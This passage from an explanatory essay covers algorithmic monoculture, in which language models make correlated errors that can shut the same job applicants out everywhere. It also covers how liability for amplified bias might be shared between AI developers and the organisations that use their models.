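
An employer may not avoid the problem by choosing a different company's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

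They then simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 models. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. If all had used the same model, 75% would have got none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of those people were presumably unsuitable rather than wrongly rejected.

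Shared systems also helped some applicants. The simulation had a fixed number of jobs, so roughly the same number of people found work whether or not firms shared a model. Successful applicants got jobs they liked more when every firm used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. People who couldn't send many applications were also at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

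*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that estimates of this kind can fall almost to zero under a different baseline. Some questions have one very tempting wrong answer, which unrelated models, or people, would often choose. Agreement of 60% is well above what random guessing would produce but may not be far above what independent reasoners would produce on the same questions. This weakens the claim that the models are unusually alike. An applicant is still shut out when the systems all make the same mistake, whether or not they have anything else in common.

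Copies of one model are a clearer case. When errors have an average correlation of ρ, N forecasters are worth about this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A company that asks ten copies for a second opinion gets much less reassurance than it may think.

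### Who is responsible for a harm that AI "only" amplifies?

The people an AI learned from are not solely responsible for a harm it amplifies. If a three-point lean in the data becomes a 15-point lean in the output, the extra 12 points required both the data and the training, so blaming one doesn't excuse the other. Courts apply a similar principle when they hold a careless driver liable for the full injury to a pedestrian with unusually fragile bones. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company can't defend itself simply by saying that a user was vulnerable before the conversation began.

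A developer might still have other defences. People don't usually hold someone responsible for a harm that they could not have foreseen, or could have prevented only with unreasonable effort or expense. A megaphone maker isn't to blame for what people shout, but that comparison suits a word processor better than a feed, which amplifies some voices more than others. Each published audit also weakens the excuse that a harm was unforeseeable, since a developer that has read the results can foresee it. And if Mullainathan is right that software is easier to fix than people, developers have less excuse for leaving a known bias in place.

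Toyama's law puts more of the responsibility on the institution that uses the technology. Better software would not have protected Dutch parents from a rule that let the authority reclaim everything because of a missing signature. But an institution can change its rules only if it knows how the software behaves.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore propose that AI developers share liability with the organisations that use their models, just as a manufacturer and a builder can both be liable for mouldy drywall. The developer's share would be larger if it had failed to disclose a bias. They also suggest a tax that rises with a model's bias and with its sales or use. Regulators would first need to agree on how to measure bias, and hiring audits often produce conflicting results. The tax could also protect recruiters who are more biased than the software from competition, unless regulators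 compared the software's bias with theirs.

Responsibility for total exclusion is harder to assign. Each of the ten employers can truthfully say that it rejects no more good applicants than before, and an audit of any one of them would find nothing new. Kim and colleagues point out that laws such as New York City's require audits of hiring algorithms, but researchers have hardly studied what happens when several firms share one. The vendor is usually the only party that could count how many people its system rejects everywhere. It could also reduce that number by deciding close calls partly at random for each employer, as Jain, Creel and Wilson proposed in 2024, which would give applicants near the cut-off ten chances instead of one.
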